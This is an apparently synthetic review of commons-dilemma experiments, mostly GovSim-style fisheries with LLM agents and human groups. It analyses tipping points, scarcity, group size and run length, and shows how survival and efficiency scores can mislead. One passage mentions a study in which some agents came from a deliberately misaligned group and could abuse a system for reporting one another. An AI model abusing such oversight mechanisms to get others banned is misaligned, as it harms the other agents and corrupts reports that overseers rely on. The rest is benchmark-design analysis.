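A laboratory experiment in Stockholm tested whether a known tipping point makes groups more careful. It had 150 participants in 41 groups, most of them with four members. Each group shared a stock of 50 units, and each unit a participant harvested was worth 5 Swedish kronor. Participants could talk face to face whenever they liked and did not know when the game would end.

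In 21 groups, regrowth followed a stepped version of the logistic curve, with a maximum sustainable yield of 9 units. In the other 20 groups, the curve was the same for stocks of 20 units or more, but regrowth dropped from 7 units to 1 when the stock fell below 20. A group then had to rebuild the stock to 25 units to restore normal regrowth.

The design separates arithmetic from behaviour unusually well because both versions have the same best plan, which is to take 25 units in the first period and 9 in every later one. This plan keeps the stock clear of the tipping point, so the two resources are identical for a group that follows it.

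Groups that faced the tipping point nevertheless managed the resource more efficiently and overharvested less often. The difference persisted among groups that had made agreements and kept them. These groups earned 85 to 87 per cent of the possible total with the tipping point and 66 to 69 per cent without it, depending on how the researchers defined them. The groups with a tipping point fell short of the possible total mostly because they harvested too little.

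The researchers attribute the result to better communication, since the danger gave people a reason to reach an agreement. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because participants rated their group's communication after the game, and those in successful groups may have remembered their discussions as more effective than they were. Groups facing the tipping point also understood the resource somewhat less well, so better calculation is unlikely to be the cause.

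Fishers in a village in Thailand's Phuket province played a similar game. *Avoiding catastrophic collapse in smallscale fisheries through inefficient cooperation* (2023) reports that groups facing a possible sudden drop in regrowth were more likely to form cooperative agreements than other groups. As in Stockholm, people cooperated more, though not in the most profitable way.

An uncertain threat has a weaker effect. Schill, Lindahl and Crépin (2015) told groups that the drop in regrowth existed with a probability of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1. The probability did not affect how likely people were to push the resource past the critical level. But when the drop was certain or very likely, groups seemed readier to agree on a common strategy at the start, and groups that did so were more likely to avoid the drop.

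Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied uncertainty about where a threshold lies, rather than whether it exists, in a game where people contribute money to prevent a disaster. Groups coordinated much better on a known threshold than on one that could lie anywhere within a range. This is partly because the contribution that reaches a known threshold removes the whole danger. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

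A shared fishery might be less sensitive to this kind of uncertainty. Its users start with a full stock, safely above the collapse point, so they can stay at a level that has already proved harmless. In the contribution game, people start at zero, and disaster follows if they contribute nothing.

*Collective action and individual adaptation in natural resource management*, a thesis in experimental economics, reports that group members cooperated less after an outside shock to their resource, but that knowing about a critical threshold still helped them coordinate. Scarcity affected cooperation more than the experience of the shock did.

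### Warnings in a fishery for AI agents

Agents get far more help in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery than in GovSim. The fishery holds up to 3,000 fish, and the stock grows logistically at r = 0.3. Between 4 and 20 agents may each take up to 100 fish per round. Agents read in the prompt that overfishing can cause a collapse, but they don't learn the growth rate or the cut-off. Before every harvest, however, they see whether the stock is growing, stable or declining. They get a caution when the stock falls below 40 per cent of capacity and a warning of imminent collapse below 20 per cent. They can also talk before the first harvest.

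The first warning comes early enough to be useful, because at 1,200 fish, or 40 per cent, the lake can still support a total catch of 200 per round, close to its maximum of 225. At 600 fish it can support about 121.

Four scripted agents who always catch 100 fish each show how much the warnings could do on their own. Under the published growth rule, their stock is first below 40 per cent going into the tenth harvest and first below 20 per cent going into the thirteenth, which empties the lake. If the agents are also told to catch nothing in any round that begins with a warning, they fish only when the lake holds at least 1,200 fish, so they always leave at least 800 and the stock never collapses. After the first warning, they mostly alternate between full catches and none, together averaging about 200 fish per round.

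These agents know nothing about regrowth and have no concern for one another, but they would have a perfect survival rate. A high score in a lake with such warnings may therefore show only that the agents heed warnings, which is useful but different from working out a limit and agreeing to respect it.

The warnings do not help every group, though, because the warning level is fixed. A group that overfishes slowly gets several rounds' notice, but one that overfishes quickly gets none. For example, sixteen agents who catch 100 fish each leave 1,400 after the first harvest, and these grow to 1,624. No warning appears because the stock is still above 40 per cent. The second harvest leaves 24 fish, and the fishery collapses.

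Ye and Steinhardt built the fishery to study whether agents abuse a system for reporting one another, not to test the warnings. Their additional tests varied the model, the amount of fine-tuning data and the intensity of competition, but kept the warnings. The agents also had instructions to fish sustainably, could have one another banned, and in half the cases came from a deliberately misaligned group. Runs could end because fewer than two agents remained, even with plenty of fish in the lake. Under these conditions, how long the fishery lasted would be a poor measure of cooperation.

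### Do language models respond to the danger?

No published experiment seems to have moved or hidden the collapse threshold of a regrowing resource to see how language-model agents respond. The closest test varies the risk of catastrophe in a contribution game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120 units, a catastrophe wiped out everyone's remaining savings with probability p.

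If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 of their 40 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 with probability 1 − p, for an average of 40(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5. Below that, the group does better on average by contributing nothing, and above it by reaching the target exactly.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 1. They ran ten games for each combination, with six copies of one model in every game. Four of the models contributed roughly an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which made every contribution a pure loss. In earlier experiments with people, groups reached the target mostly when the risk was high.

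The prompt hinted at the equal split and said that the group "must" reach the target, but removing the hint or the normative wording made little difference. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk.

Misunderstanding the odds does not fully explain the pattern either. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount. Llama-3-70B's choices in GovSim's pasture scenario similarly did not match its calculations.

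All of these games had a fixed, known target, so they do not test how models respond to an uncertain threshold. They suggest that an easily divided target can influence these models more than the danger of missing it. If this also holds for harvesting, making a collapse more likely or more severe would change the models' catches less than telling each model how much it may take, but it would still change how many runs fail.

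A direct test would run GovSim's lake with collapse points of, say, 5, 20 and 40 tons, and tell only half of the groups the collapse point. Any difference in survival among the uninformed groups at different collapse points would come from the arithmetic, since their prompts would be the same. If informed and uninformed groups differed at the same collapse point, that difference would come from behaviour. The total catch in the first month would be the cleanest measure of this change in behaviour because no group would yet have seen a collapse.

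Researchers with GovSim's original records could partly answer this question without new runs. The agents never learned where the collapse cut-off was, so researchers could apply a higher one to the same stock levels and count how many surviving groups would have failed. Testing a lower cut-off would need new runs, because the simulation stopped at 5 tons and the agents never had a chance to let the lake recover.

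## What do results mean when the resource cannot support everyone?

In the standard GovSim, an agent that catches nothing for a year loses only income. If agents must eat to survive, catching too little can be as fatal as catching too much, and the group may need more fish than the lake can replace.

Suppose each of N agents needs at least m units per round. Regrowth can feed all of them indefinitely only if

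N·m ≤ maximum sustainable yield

If the agents want more than the yield but need less, restraint solves the problem. The energy agents at a demand-to-yield ratio of 1.2 were in this position. If the agents need more than the yield, restraint cannot keep everyone alive on regrowth alone, and an equal split gives each agent less than the m units it needs per round. The group has to find food elsewhere, live on savings or shrink. Savings of B units cover the shortage for B / (N·m − yield) rounds, so a short run can make a resource look sustainable when it cannot support the group. The foraging desert is the extreme case, because it cannot support even one agent.

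### Five agents who each need seven fish

Gregory Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* uses a fishery, GovSim-SelfGovern, with lakes on both sides of this line. Each of its five agents needs 7 fish per round for twelve rounds and starves if its catch and personal account cannot cover this. All three lakes start full at 100 fish and keep GovSim's doubling rule. One lake's capacity stays at 100, while the capacities of the other two fall by up to 15 per round, one to 65 and the other to 56.

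| Final capacity | Sustainable yield per round | Need of five agents | Surplus or shortage | Agents the yield can feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | +15 | 7 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | −2.5 | 4 |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | −7 | 4 |

The 65-fish lake cannot feed five agents forever, but it can feed them for twelve rounds if they save early. Suppose they always catch half the lake's capacity, which is 50, 42.5 and 35 fish in the first three rounds. They eat 105 of these 127.5 fish and save 22.5. From then on they catch 32.5 per round and take 2.5 from their savings, which last exactly nine more rounds. Rehm therefore describes this lake as having no slack.

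Agents who knew that the capacity was about to fall could do better by first catching the fish that the smaller lake could not hold, which would otherwise be lost. In the first round the group could take 57.5 fish, because the remaining 42.5 would still double to the next capacity of 85. Continuing in this way would leave the group 17.5 fish to spare after twelve rounds. Early restraint is a mistake here because five agents who catch only what they eat save nothing, and by round 7 the lake holds 30 fish when they need 35.

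In the 56-fish lake, the same far-sighted plan saves 44.5 fish in the first three rounds, but the shortage is now 7 per round. If the agents live on savings for as long as possible and then run the lake down, they reach the last round with 24 fish. The lake is therefore only 11 fish short of what five agents need over the whole game.

The published results suggest that the lakes actually supplied slightly more fish than the stated schedule allows. In the lake that stayed at 100, GPT-5.4 Mini's groups shared their catch equally and had an efficiency of exactly 70 per cent in every run without laws, which is 420 fish over twelve rounds, or 7 per agent per round. On the stated schedule, a script that always takes 7 fish per agent would run short in round 6 of the 56-fish game, for a total catch of 189. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups lasted seven rounds in every run and caught about 227. If the stock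 followed the capacity cuts one round late, the script would last seven rounds and catch 224. The same delay explains why the model's groups lasted eight rounds in the 65-fish game.

With that delay, five agents with perfect foresight could save 59.5 fish in the first four rounds of the 56-fish game and would need only 56 of those fish for the remaining eight rounds. All five could then have narrowly survived on the lake that Rehm calls fatal.

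### Survival with and without laws

Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with five random seeds each, so every condition has 40 runs. The agents could fish and talk in all of the main conditions, and in half of them they could also write laws as short Python programs. A sandbox tested each proposed law on a copy of the game, and the agents voted on it. Enacted laws ran automatically in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move fish between accounts or remove members.

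The main score, intact survival, is the share of runs that last twelve rounds without anyone starving. The table also gives the average number of agents alive at the end, counting a run that ended early as zero.

| Final capacity | Intact survival, no laws | Intact survival, laws | Survivors, no laws | Survivors, laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% | 3.12 | 3.98 |
| 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
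| 56 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The evidence that laws helped in the abundant lake is weaker than the uncorrected p-value implies. In 15 matched pairs of runs, only one of the two groups survived intact, and in 12 of those pairs it was the group with laws (p = 0.035). Correcting for the six such comparisons Rehm ran raises the p-value to 0.211. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

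A shortage of fish explains very little of the failure in the 56-fish lake. The lake's yield can feed four of the five agents, so even on the strictest reading the shortage should account for only one death, yet on average fewer than one agent survived. The 65-fish lake could have fed all five, and the outcome there was nearly as bad.

Agents could also starve while fish were plentiful. Without laws, Mistral Large 3's groups never exceeded the sustainable catch in the lake that stayed at 100. All five runs lasted the full twelve rounds, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive by the end. These groups would get a perfect score on GovSim's survival rate.

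Intact survival has a different limitation. It doesn't penalize removing members, so a group that expels almost everyone can score the same as one that saves everyone. In the 56-fish lake, the only intact run with laws had enacted a law that removed four of the five members.

### How a treasury and more reasoning reached the same score

In the 56-fish game, adding a shared treasury that started with 100 fish raised intact survival from 1 run in 40 (2.5 per cent) to 11 in 40 (27.5 per cent). Extended reasoning, which let the models work through a problem at length before proposing laws and making decisions, produced the same increase on its own. The uncorrected p-values are 0.002 for the treasury and 0.006 for reasoning.

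The treasury let a group solve the problem without removing anyone. On the stated schedule, the shortage of 7 fish per round lasts nine rounds, so 63 fish would cover it if the group kept the lake full. But the agents could use the treasury only if they passed a law to distribute it. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members alive, and the eleventh removed someone. All eleven came from three models: Qwen 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3.

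Having fish in store was therefore not enough. One Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to top up poor members' accounts, but the law did not deduct the fish from the treasury. The simulation does not allow laws to create fish, so it cancelled the payment every time. The law had passed its sandbox test because nobody was poor enough that day to trigger a payment.

Extended reasoning did not change the supply of fish, and all eleven groups that succeeded with it survived by reducing their membership. Agents had already proposed this without extended reasoning, writing 147 laws that could remove members and passing 5. With extended reasoning, they wrote 156 and passed 47. GPT-5.4 Nano accounts for 29 of those 47, although it had proposed no such laws without extended reasoning.

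Despite the equal scores, runs that lasted twelve rounds ended with an average of about 4.3 agents alive with the treasury and about 2.2 with extended reasoning. The lake could have fed four, so the reasoning groups usually lost more members than the shortage required.

### Why a late removal has to be larger

Delay may explain part of that excess. Suppose the lake has just fallen to 56 fish and all five agents keep eating:

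1. At 56 fish, the group can take 28 without shrinking the stock, which feeds four agents. Removing one member is enough.
2. If all five eat first, they take 35 and leave 21, which grow to 42. The sustainable catch is now 21, enough for three agents.
3. If all five eat again, they leave 7, which grow to 14. The sustainable catch is 7, enough for one.

Two rounds of delay raise the number who have to leave from one to four. In the 56-fish games, all seven groups that first removed someone in the first three rounds survived intact, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. Rehm treats this as suggestive because the numbers are small and healthier groups may have acted earlier, but the arithmetic on delay also supports removing someone early.

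Voting caused much of the delay. In the 56-fish games without the treasury or extended reasoning, agents voted on 118 laws whose sandbox test showed which members would be removed, and passed 2. Of the 118 laws, 91 would have removed at least two members at once. Members who would have been removed voted yes 6 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who would have stayed.

In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on the same removal law with different trigger levels. The law won 8 per cent of votes when it would remove a named member at once and 55 per cent when it would do so only if the stock fell further. Agents thus preferred the later trigger, even though one removal might no longer be enough by then.

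Intact survival reached only 15 per cent even when a single agent could enact laws alone and all of its removal laws took effect, so voting was not the only obstacle.

### A run that ends when one agent starves

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also gave their fishers a minimum need, but scored its effects more strictly, because a run ends as soon as one agent starves. Ten agents share a lake, choose how hard to fish, see how well some of the others are doing and vote on a common rule. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. A run also ends if the stock collapses, and runs with language models last at most 50 rounds.

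The stock grows logistically, at a rate r of 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one. The paper lists one carrying capacity, K = 300, so the environments appear to differ only in how fast the fish regrow. The maximum sustainable yield, rK/4, is 15 fish per round in the harsh environment and 45 in the rich one, or 1.5 and 4.5 per agent.

Whether the harsh lake can support everyone depends on how much each agent has to eat, which the published parameters do not include. Both lakes can support everyone if each agent needs 1 fish per round, but only the rich lake can if each needs 3. The group could fish a full lake down from 300 to 150 once and save the catch, but over 50 rounds that would raise the harsh lake's limit only to about 1.8 fish per agent per round. An early end in the harsh lake could therefore result from poor management or from a food requirement that the lake could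 never have met.

Gupta and colleagues first ran scripted agents, giving "altruistic" and "selfish" agents different ranges of fishing effort. Altruistic groups lasted longer in the harsh environment. In the rich one, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups did better than altruistic groups because they fished enough to avoid starving. A benchmark that counts a low catch as cooperation would rank the altruists first in both environments.

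The language models started with written attitudes instead, such as the altruistic "Preserve the lake for future generations" or the selfish "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". In the harsh environment, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early with either attitude. In the rich environment, groups of smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, and some altruistic groups starved.

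The benchmark also separated models more clearly in the rich environment, where differences between models accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, compared with 6 per cent in the harsh one. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich lake. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 levelled off at around 30 rounds with lower catches, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to a more conservative or altruistic tendency. Survival time alone does not show whether these runs ended because the agents used up the lake or because one went hungry beside a healthy stock. The first problem would call for smaller catches and the second for larger ones.

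### Does scarcity make agents more or less restrained?

The evidence from people is mixed. *Resource scarcity and democratic elections in commons dilemmas* (Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau, 2015) reports an experiment in Ethiopia about cutting trees in a communal forest. Participants who faced scarcity cooperated less than those with a more abundant forest.

But people can still show restraint when a resource regrows slowly. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), human groups collected apples that regrew more slowly than in the standard game, over a run four times as long. They kept the resource in good condition under almost all of the disturbances the researchers introduced. The language-model groups did not take part because they had already exhausted the apples in the easier version, so their absence is not evidence of how scarcity changes their behaviour.

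Comparing one scarce setting with one abundant setting can't show whether restraint changes steadily between them. For example, people might save more under a mild shortage but take as much as they can under a severe one.

Results are also mixed among language models. *The Energy Society* (2026) puts agents under survival pressure by making them spend energy to act and complete jobs to earn it. When the number of jobs per round was cut from 12 to 6, the larger models stayed active for less time on average. The three small models stayed active throughout, and when agents cooperated, two of them earned more energy per unit spent than they had with 12 jobs. They tried more of the hard jobs and spent less energy deciding what to do. Jobs are not a stock that regrows, so these results are evidence more about how agents cope with scarcity than about whether they show restraint.

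In the fishery of Rehm, models voted for their own removal more often when the resource was scarce. They voted on a fixed law that would remove the voter, and the ballot included the resource arithmetic. They approved it in 4 per cent of cases under abundance, 8 per cent when the lake could just feed everyone and 34 per cent when it could not. These were single votes taken outside a game. Adding one sentence of framing could also move the last figure to anywhere between 2.5 and 91 per cent, so it is a poor measure of a stable disposition.

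The usual measure of overfishing is no better guide, because it can count catches that the agents need for food as overfishing. Rehm measures the share of rounds in which the group catches more than half the lake's capacity. For GPT-5.4 Mini without laws, this share was 0 per cent in the lake that stayed at 100 fish, 50 per cent in the 65-fish lake and about 43 per cent in the 56-fish lake. The model seems to have taken 7 fish per agent in all three lakes for as long as the fish lasted. Its behaviour hardly changed, but in the two smaller lakes half the capacity was less than the agents had to eat.

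### Scoring against the best attainable result

A fair score compares a group's result with the best result its resource allowed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that best result for the shared energy reserve by working out what a planner acting for the whole group could achieve. Rehm gives a similar figure for one of the voting tests, in which the lake starts with 56 fish. The lake can supply at most 364 fish in twelve rounds: 28 in each of the first eleven and all 56 in the last. Five agents need 420 fish over those rounds and four need 336, so the lake can support four agents but not five.

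That maximum does not apply to the main games, which start with 100 fish. If each capacity cut reduces the stock one round later, a group can catch up to 451.5 fish in the 56-fish game and 487.5 in the 65-fish game. GPT-5.4 Mini's figures imply that efficiency is the catch divided by 600 fish in every lake, so even groups that caught the maximum would score well below 100 per cent in the two shrinking lakes. The table rescales the average efficiency of groups without laws.

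| Final capacity | Reported efficiency | Highest attainable efficiency | Share of the attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7% | 100% | 67% |
| 65 | 44.1% | 81% | 54% |
| 56 | 41.5% | 75% | 55% |

The reported figures drop by about 25 percentage points from the most abundant lake to the scarcest, but the rescaled figures drop by only 12. Rescaling also removes the small difference between the two shrinking lakes.

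The largest possible catch is still the wrong measure of survival, because fish caught in the last round cannot feed anyone earlier. The maximum number of survivors is the most people a plan can feed in every round. That number is five in the lakes that end at 100 and 65 fish. It is at least four in the lake that ends at 56 fish, and five if the capacity cuts took effect late.

The agents also had less information than a planner who knows the whole schedule, so that planner is a demanding comparison. The published rules in the law-writing prompt give the capacity as 100 tons and do not mention a coming decline, although the agents could read the current capacity. In the 65-fish lake, however, agents could have saved everyone without foresight by catching half the current capacity each round and storing what they did not eat.

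Benchmarks should also report how much of a score a simple script would achieve. Five scripted agents who each take 7 fish would all survive in the lake that stays at 100, which beats the models' 75 per cent with laws. In the 65-fish lake, all five would die using the same script but survive under good management. Of the three lakes, this is the one where the agents' choices can affect the outcome most, and only 2 of 40 groups kept every member alive there, with or without laws.

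## Do group size and the number of rounds change the verdict?

The lake that shrank to 56 fish could feed four agents but not five, so adding one agent can make a resource unmanageable. The number of rounds can also change the score, since a stock that would run out in round 15 counts as a success if the run stops after round 12.

### More agents on the same lake

If a designer adds agents to GovSim without changing the lake, each agent's sustainable share shrinks. From a full lake, each of n agents can sustainably take 50/n tons, which is about 16.7 tons with three agents, 10 with five, 6.25 with eight and 2.5 with twenty. If each agent's catch stays fixed, adding agents has a similar effect to slowing regrowth. A catch of 10 tons each is well within the limit for three agents and exactly at the limit for five. With eight agents, the remaining fish would have to multiply fivefold each month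 to replace the catch.

The temptation to overfish grows too. Suppose all but one of the agents take their fair share of a full lake, and the last agent takes everything else. Its catch is

100 − (n − 1)·50/n = (n + 1)·50/n

or n + 1 times its fair share. If a run lasts fewer than n + 1 months, an agent that cares only about its own catch does better by emptying the lake in the first month than by taking its fair share throughout. With five agents and twelve months, restraint brings 120 tons and emptying the lake brings 60. With twenty agents, restraint brings only 30 tons and emptying the lake brings 52.5.

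*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* compared groups of eight and twenty GPT-4.1 agents on a 100-ton lake with a random growth multiplier, in runs of up to six rounds. Without a leader, groups of eight survived 3.5 rounds on average, and 30 per cent lasted all six. All the leaderless groups of twenty emptied the lake in the first round. Other groups elected a leader each round, whose harvesting plan guided everyone. These groups had similar survival rates at both sizes, with 80 per cent for eight agents and 90 per cent for twenty.

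Group size alone may explain most of the leaderless result. An average request of 5 tons leaves 60 tons in the lake with eight agents but none with twenty, so the larger groups could have failed without being any greedier.

The leaders' own catches are better evidence of behaviour. In some groups, the same leader stayed in charge throughout and was told to value the others' results as well as its own. These leaders caught 3.85 tons per round in groups of eight and 1.50 in groups of twenty. Both figures are about 60 per cent of the sustainable share at the average multiplier of 2, so these leaders did adjust to group size.

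Shen and colleagues ran GovSim's fishery with groups of three and five agents to test prompt wording, not group size. Three agents have an easier task because each can safely take 16 tons from a full lake. Even so, three GPT-4.1 agents scored about 81 points lower on a 100-point sustainability index when the prompt described their relations as entirely negative instead of entirely positive. Groups of five also usually scored higher when the prompt described positive relations.

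### A resource that grows with the group

Adding agents to a lake of fixed size changes both the amount of fish available per agent and the agents' incentives. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a resource that scales with the group, so the amount available per agent stays the same.

In each round, an agent either cooperates and takes S/(2n), or defects and takes S/n, where S is the current stock and n is the number of agents. The group takes half the stock if everyone cooperates, as in GovSim at the sustainability threshold, and all of it if everyone defects. The stock x left after the harvest grows to x + 2x(1 − x/k), capped at the capacity k.

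If a share c of the agents cooperate, they leave x = cS/2. Inserting this into the growth rule gives the next round's stock:

S · (3c/2 − c²S/(2k))

The number of agents has dropped out, so only the share who cooperate matters. Two results follow for a group in which c stays the same:

1. When the stock is very low, the second term in the bracket is close to zero, and the stock is multiplied by about 3c/2 per round. It recovers only if c is greater than two thirds.
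2. The stock stops changing when the bracket equals 1, which happens at S = k(3c − 2)/c².

With full cooperation, the stock stays at k. One permanent defector among four agents makes c three quarters, and the stock settles at about 44 per cent of capacity. One defector among three agents makes c exactly two thirds, and the stock settles at zero.

But that decline is slow. With one defector among three agents, about 18 per cent of capacity remains at the start of round 20, the study's last round. With one among four, 46 per cent remains. Larger groups can tolerate more defectors in total, up to 21 among 64 agents or 85 among 256.

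The reward for defecting depends on group size, even though the resource behaves the same way at every size. If three agents always cooperate and the fourth always defects, the defector earns about 15 per cent more over 20 rounds than it would by cooperating. This advantage comes from the early rounds, while the stock is still high. Once the stock has settled, the defector earns 11 per cent less per round than it would under full cooperation, and after about 50 rounds its total is lower too. A lone defector among 64 agents barely affects the stock and earns almost twice as much as it would by cooperating, however long the run.

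### Strategies in groups of up to 256

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language. Each model then turned each of its strategies into a short program that played the game in its place. Each model wrote 512 programs from prompts asking for a collective-minded strategy and 512 from prompts asking for a selfish one. The researchers put these programs into groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with 200 random draws for every mix of collective and selfish strategies. The programs could react to the stock and to the number of others that had cooperated, but they could not communicate.

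A benchmark with four agents would rate Gemini more robust than Claude or GPT, but one with 64 collective-minded agents would rank it last. In groups of four, Gemini's selfish and collective-minded programs did well in every mix, even when all were selfish. In groups of 64, they reached only 50 per cent welfare efficiency when all were collective-minded, on a scale where 0 means everyone defects in the first round and 100 is the best possible total. Collective-minded groups of Claude's or GPT's programs did well at every size, while groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

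Chance may account for part of the size effect. Suppose each agent in a group always cooperates with probability 0.6 and otherwise always defects. The chance that more than two thirds of the group cooperate is 48 per cent with four agents, about 15 per cent with 64 and about 2 per cent with 256. If the probability is 0.75, the chance rises with group size, from 74 per cent with four agents to about 94 per cent with 64 and more than 99 per cent with 256. A small group can succeed or fail because of which agents happen to be in it, whereas a large group's result depends mostly on how likely each agent is to be a cooperator.

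But chance alone would not explain why Gemini's small groups did well with every mix. Its programs probably also behaved differently in larger groups. A program that cooperates only when all the others do can cooperate with three others but will almost never cooperate with 63. In a separate public goods game, Gemini's collective-minded strategies were closest to this rule.

Willis and colleagues also simulated what would happen if people copied successful strategies. Each of 512 users had a model and an attitude, and could switch to those of a randomly chosen peer, with a switch more likely if the peer had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the population that played in groups of four had a welfare efficiency of 91 per cent, and 56 per cent of users chose the collective attitude. In groups of 64, only 19 per cent chose the collective attitude and efficiency was 15 per cent, about what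 a group would score if half its members defected in every round.

The researchers suggest that small groups preserve cooperation because some of them consist entirely of collective-minded agents and earn much more than the other groups. If 56 per cent of the population is collective-minded, about one in ten four-agent groups has no selfish member, but almost no 64-agent group does. The good result in small groups also depended heavily on one model, Gemini, which 84 per cent of that population used.

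These results support the view that outcomes reflect the agents' behaviour, because the resource responded in the same way at every group size. They also show that a model's score at one group size may not predict its score at another.

### A shrinking stock can outlast the run

In that game, the agents take a share of the stock instead of a fixed amount. Overharvesting is then harder to detect, because the catch shrinks along with the stock.

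A group that takes 60 per cent of the fish in GovSim's lake every month shrinks the stock by a fifth each month but still survives the year. By then it has caught only 279 tons, less than half of what the lake could have supplied, and the stock is down to about 7 tons even after the last regrowth. If the run continued, the stock would be 4.4 tons at the start of month 15, below the collapse threshold.

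A group that takes a fixed share of the stock every month could take up to about 62 per cent and still survive the year, although only 50 per cent is sustainable. A group with a fixed quota would have to stay within 0.05 per cent of the maximum sustainable yield to survive as long. Twelve-month survival is therefore a much stricter test of fixed quotas than of fixed shares.

The group that takes 60 per cent has an efficiency of about 47 per cent, but a group that fishes cautiously could get the same score. The stock at the end of the run would distinguish the two.

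### When agents know which round is the last

Fish left in the lake at the end of a run are worth nothing to the agents. Taking 50 tons a month for eleven months and then emptying the lake in month twelve gives the largest possible catch, 650 tons, so it is good planning, at least if nothing after the run matters.

A selfish agent that knows which month is last also has less reason to hold back in earlier months. A ton left in the lake in month 11 becomes two tons in month 12, when all five agents try to take as much as they can. The agent that left it can expect to get only 0.4 tons back, so it would do better to take the ton at once. If everyone empties the lake in month 11, the same reasoning applies to month 10, and so on back to the first month.

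GovSim avoids this problem because its prompts don't include the number of rounds. They do include dates, starting on 1 January 2024, so a model might guess that the run lasts a year. The best results that Piatti and colleagues report show no sign of this. The most successful fishing groups, which had the line about the sustainable limit in their memories, caught exactly 120 tons per agent in all five runs. Emptying the lake in the final month would have raised that to 130.

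If a group already fishing at the sustainable maximum took the whole stock in the final month, its GovSim gain score would rise. Its efficiency score would not, because that measure is capped at 600 tons, and its survival time would still be twelve months. A benchmark that tells players when the game will end should compare the total catch with 650 tons instead, and should judge sustainability by the stock before the last harvest.

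Language models take advantage of knowing when a game will end. In the study by Willis and colleagues, the programs had access to the number of rounds, and the models were prompted to plan for the last one. Almost all the selfish strategies defected in the final round. Among the collective-minded strategies for the shared resource, only Gemini's showed a strong tendency to do so.

In this game, however, defecting in the final round can be best for the group. Cooperating in all 20 rounds brings the group a total of 10 times the resource's capacity, while defecting together in the last round raises the total to 10.5 times. In the public goods game, the same behaviour reduces the group's total. Final-round defections are therefore a poor measure of selfishness unless one accounts for the game being played.

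Instead of hiding the horizon, the designer could end the run at random and tell the agents that every round has the same chance of being the last. In GovSim's lake with n agents, a selfish agent would then benefit from restraint if the expected length of the run were at least n + 1 rounds and the others also took only their fair share. The chance of ending after any given round could be at most one in six with five agents, and one in 21 with twenty.

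### Matching the horizon to the growth rate

The number of rounds is a poor measure of a run's length unless we also know how fast the resource regrows. A more useful measure is the total amount the group could sustainably harvest during the run, divided by the size of a full stock.

| Benchmark | Rounds | Sustainable harvest over the run, in full stocks |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* | 6 | about 3, if the multiplier were always 2 |
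| GovSim | 12 | 6 |
| Willis and colleagues | 20 | 10 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, demand-to-yield ratio 1.2 | 24 | 3.7 |
| Danassis and colleagues, r = 1 | 500 | about 165 |
| Payne and colleagues | 1,000 | 5 |

By this measure, the 1,000-step foraging run is slightly shorter than GovSim's year, because the foraging resource grows by only 0.5 per cent per step. The 500-step fishery is far longer than either.

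Emptying the resource at once can look efficient if the benchmark runs for too few rounds. At a growth multiplier of 1.1, twelve months of sustainable fishing in a 100-ton lake yield about 109 tons, so a group that took all 100 tons in the first month would score 92 per cent for efficiency under GovSim's formula. At a multiplier of 1.05, the sustainable total is only 57 tons, and the same group would score 100 per cent.

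With capped multiplication, the sustainable harvest adds up to one full lake after g/(g − 1) rounds, which is 2 rounds at g = 2, 11 at g = 1.1 and 21 at g = 1.05. GovSim uses g = 2 and runs for twelve months, six times the 2 rounds needed. Keeping the same proportion would take 66 rounds at g = 1.1 and 126 at g = 1.05.

Detecting mild overuse can take much longer. If a group exceeds the sustainable share of the stock by a fraction e, the stock shrinks by a fraction e·(g − 1) per round. The table shows when the stock would first fall below GovSim's collapse threshold of 5 per cent.

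| Growth multiplier g | First round below the threshold, share 10% too high | First round below the threshold, share 20% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 599 | 300 |
| 1.1 | 300 | 150 |
| 1.2 | 150 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 7 |

A designer should first decide how small an excess harvest the benchmark needs to detect, then set enough rounds for that excess to cause a collapse. In GovSim, a group that takes 55 per cent of the stock every month instead of 50 would cause a collapse within thirty months.

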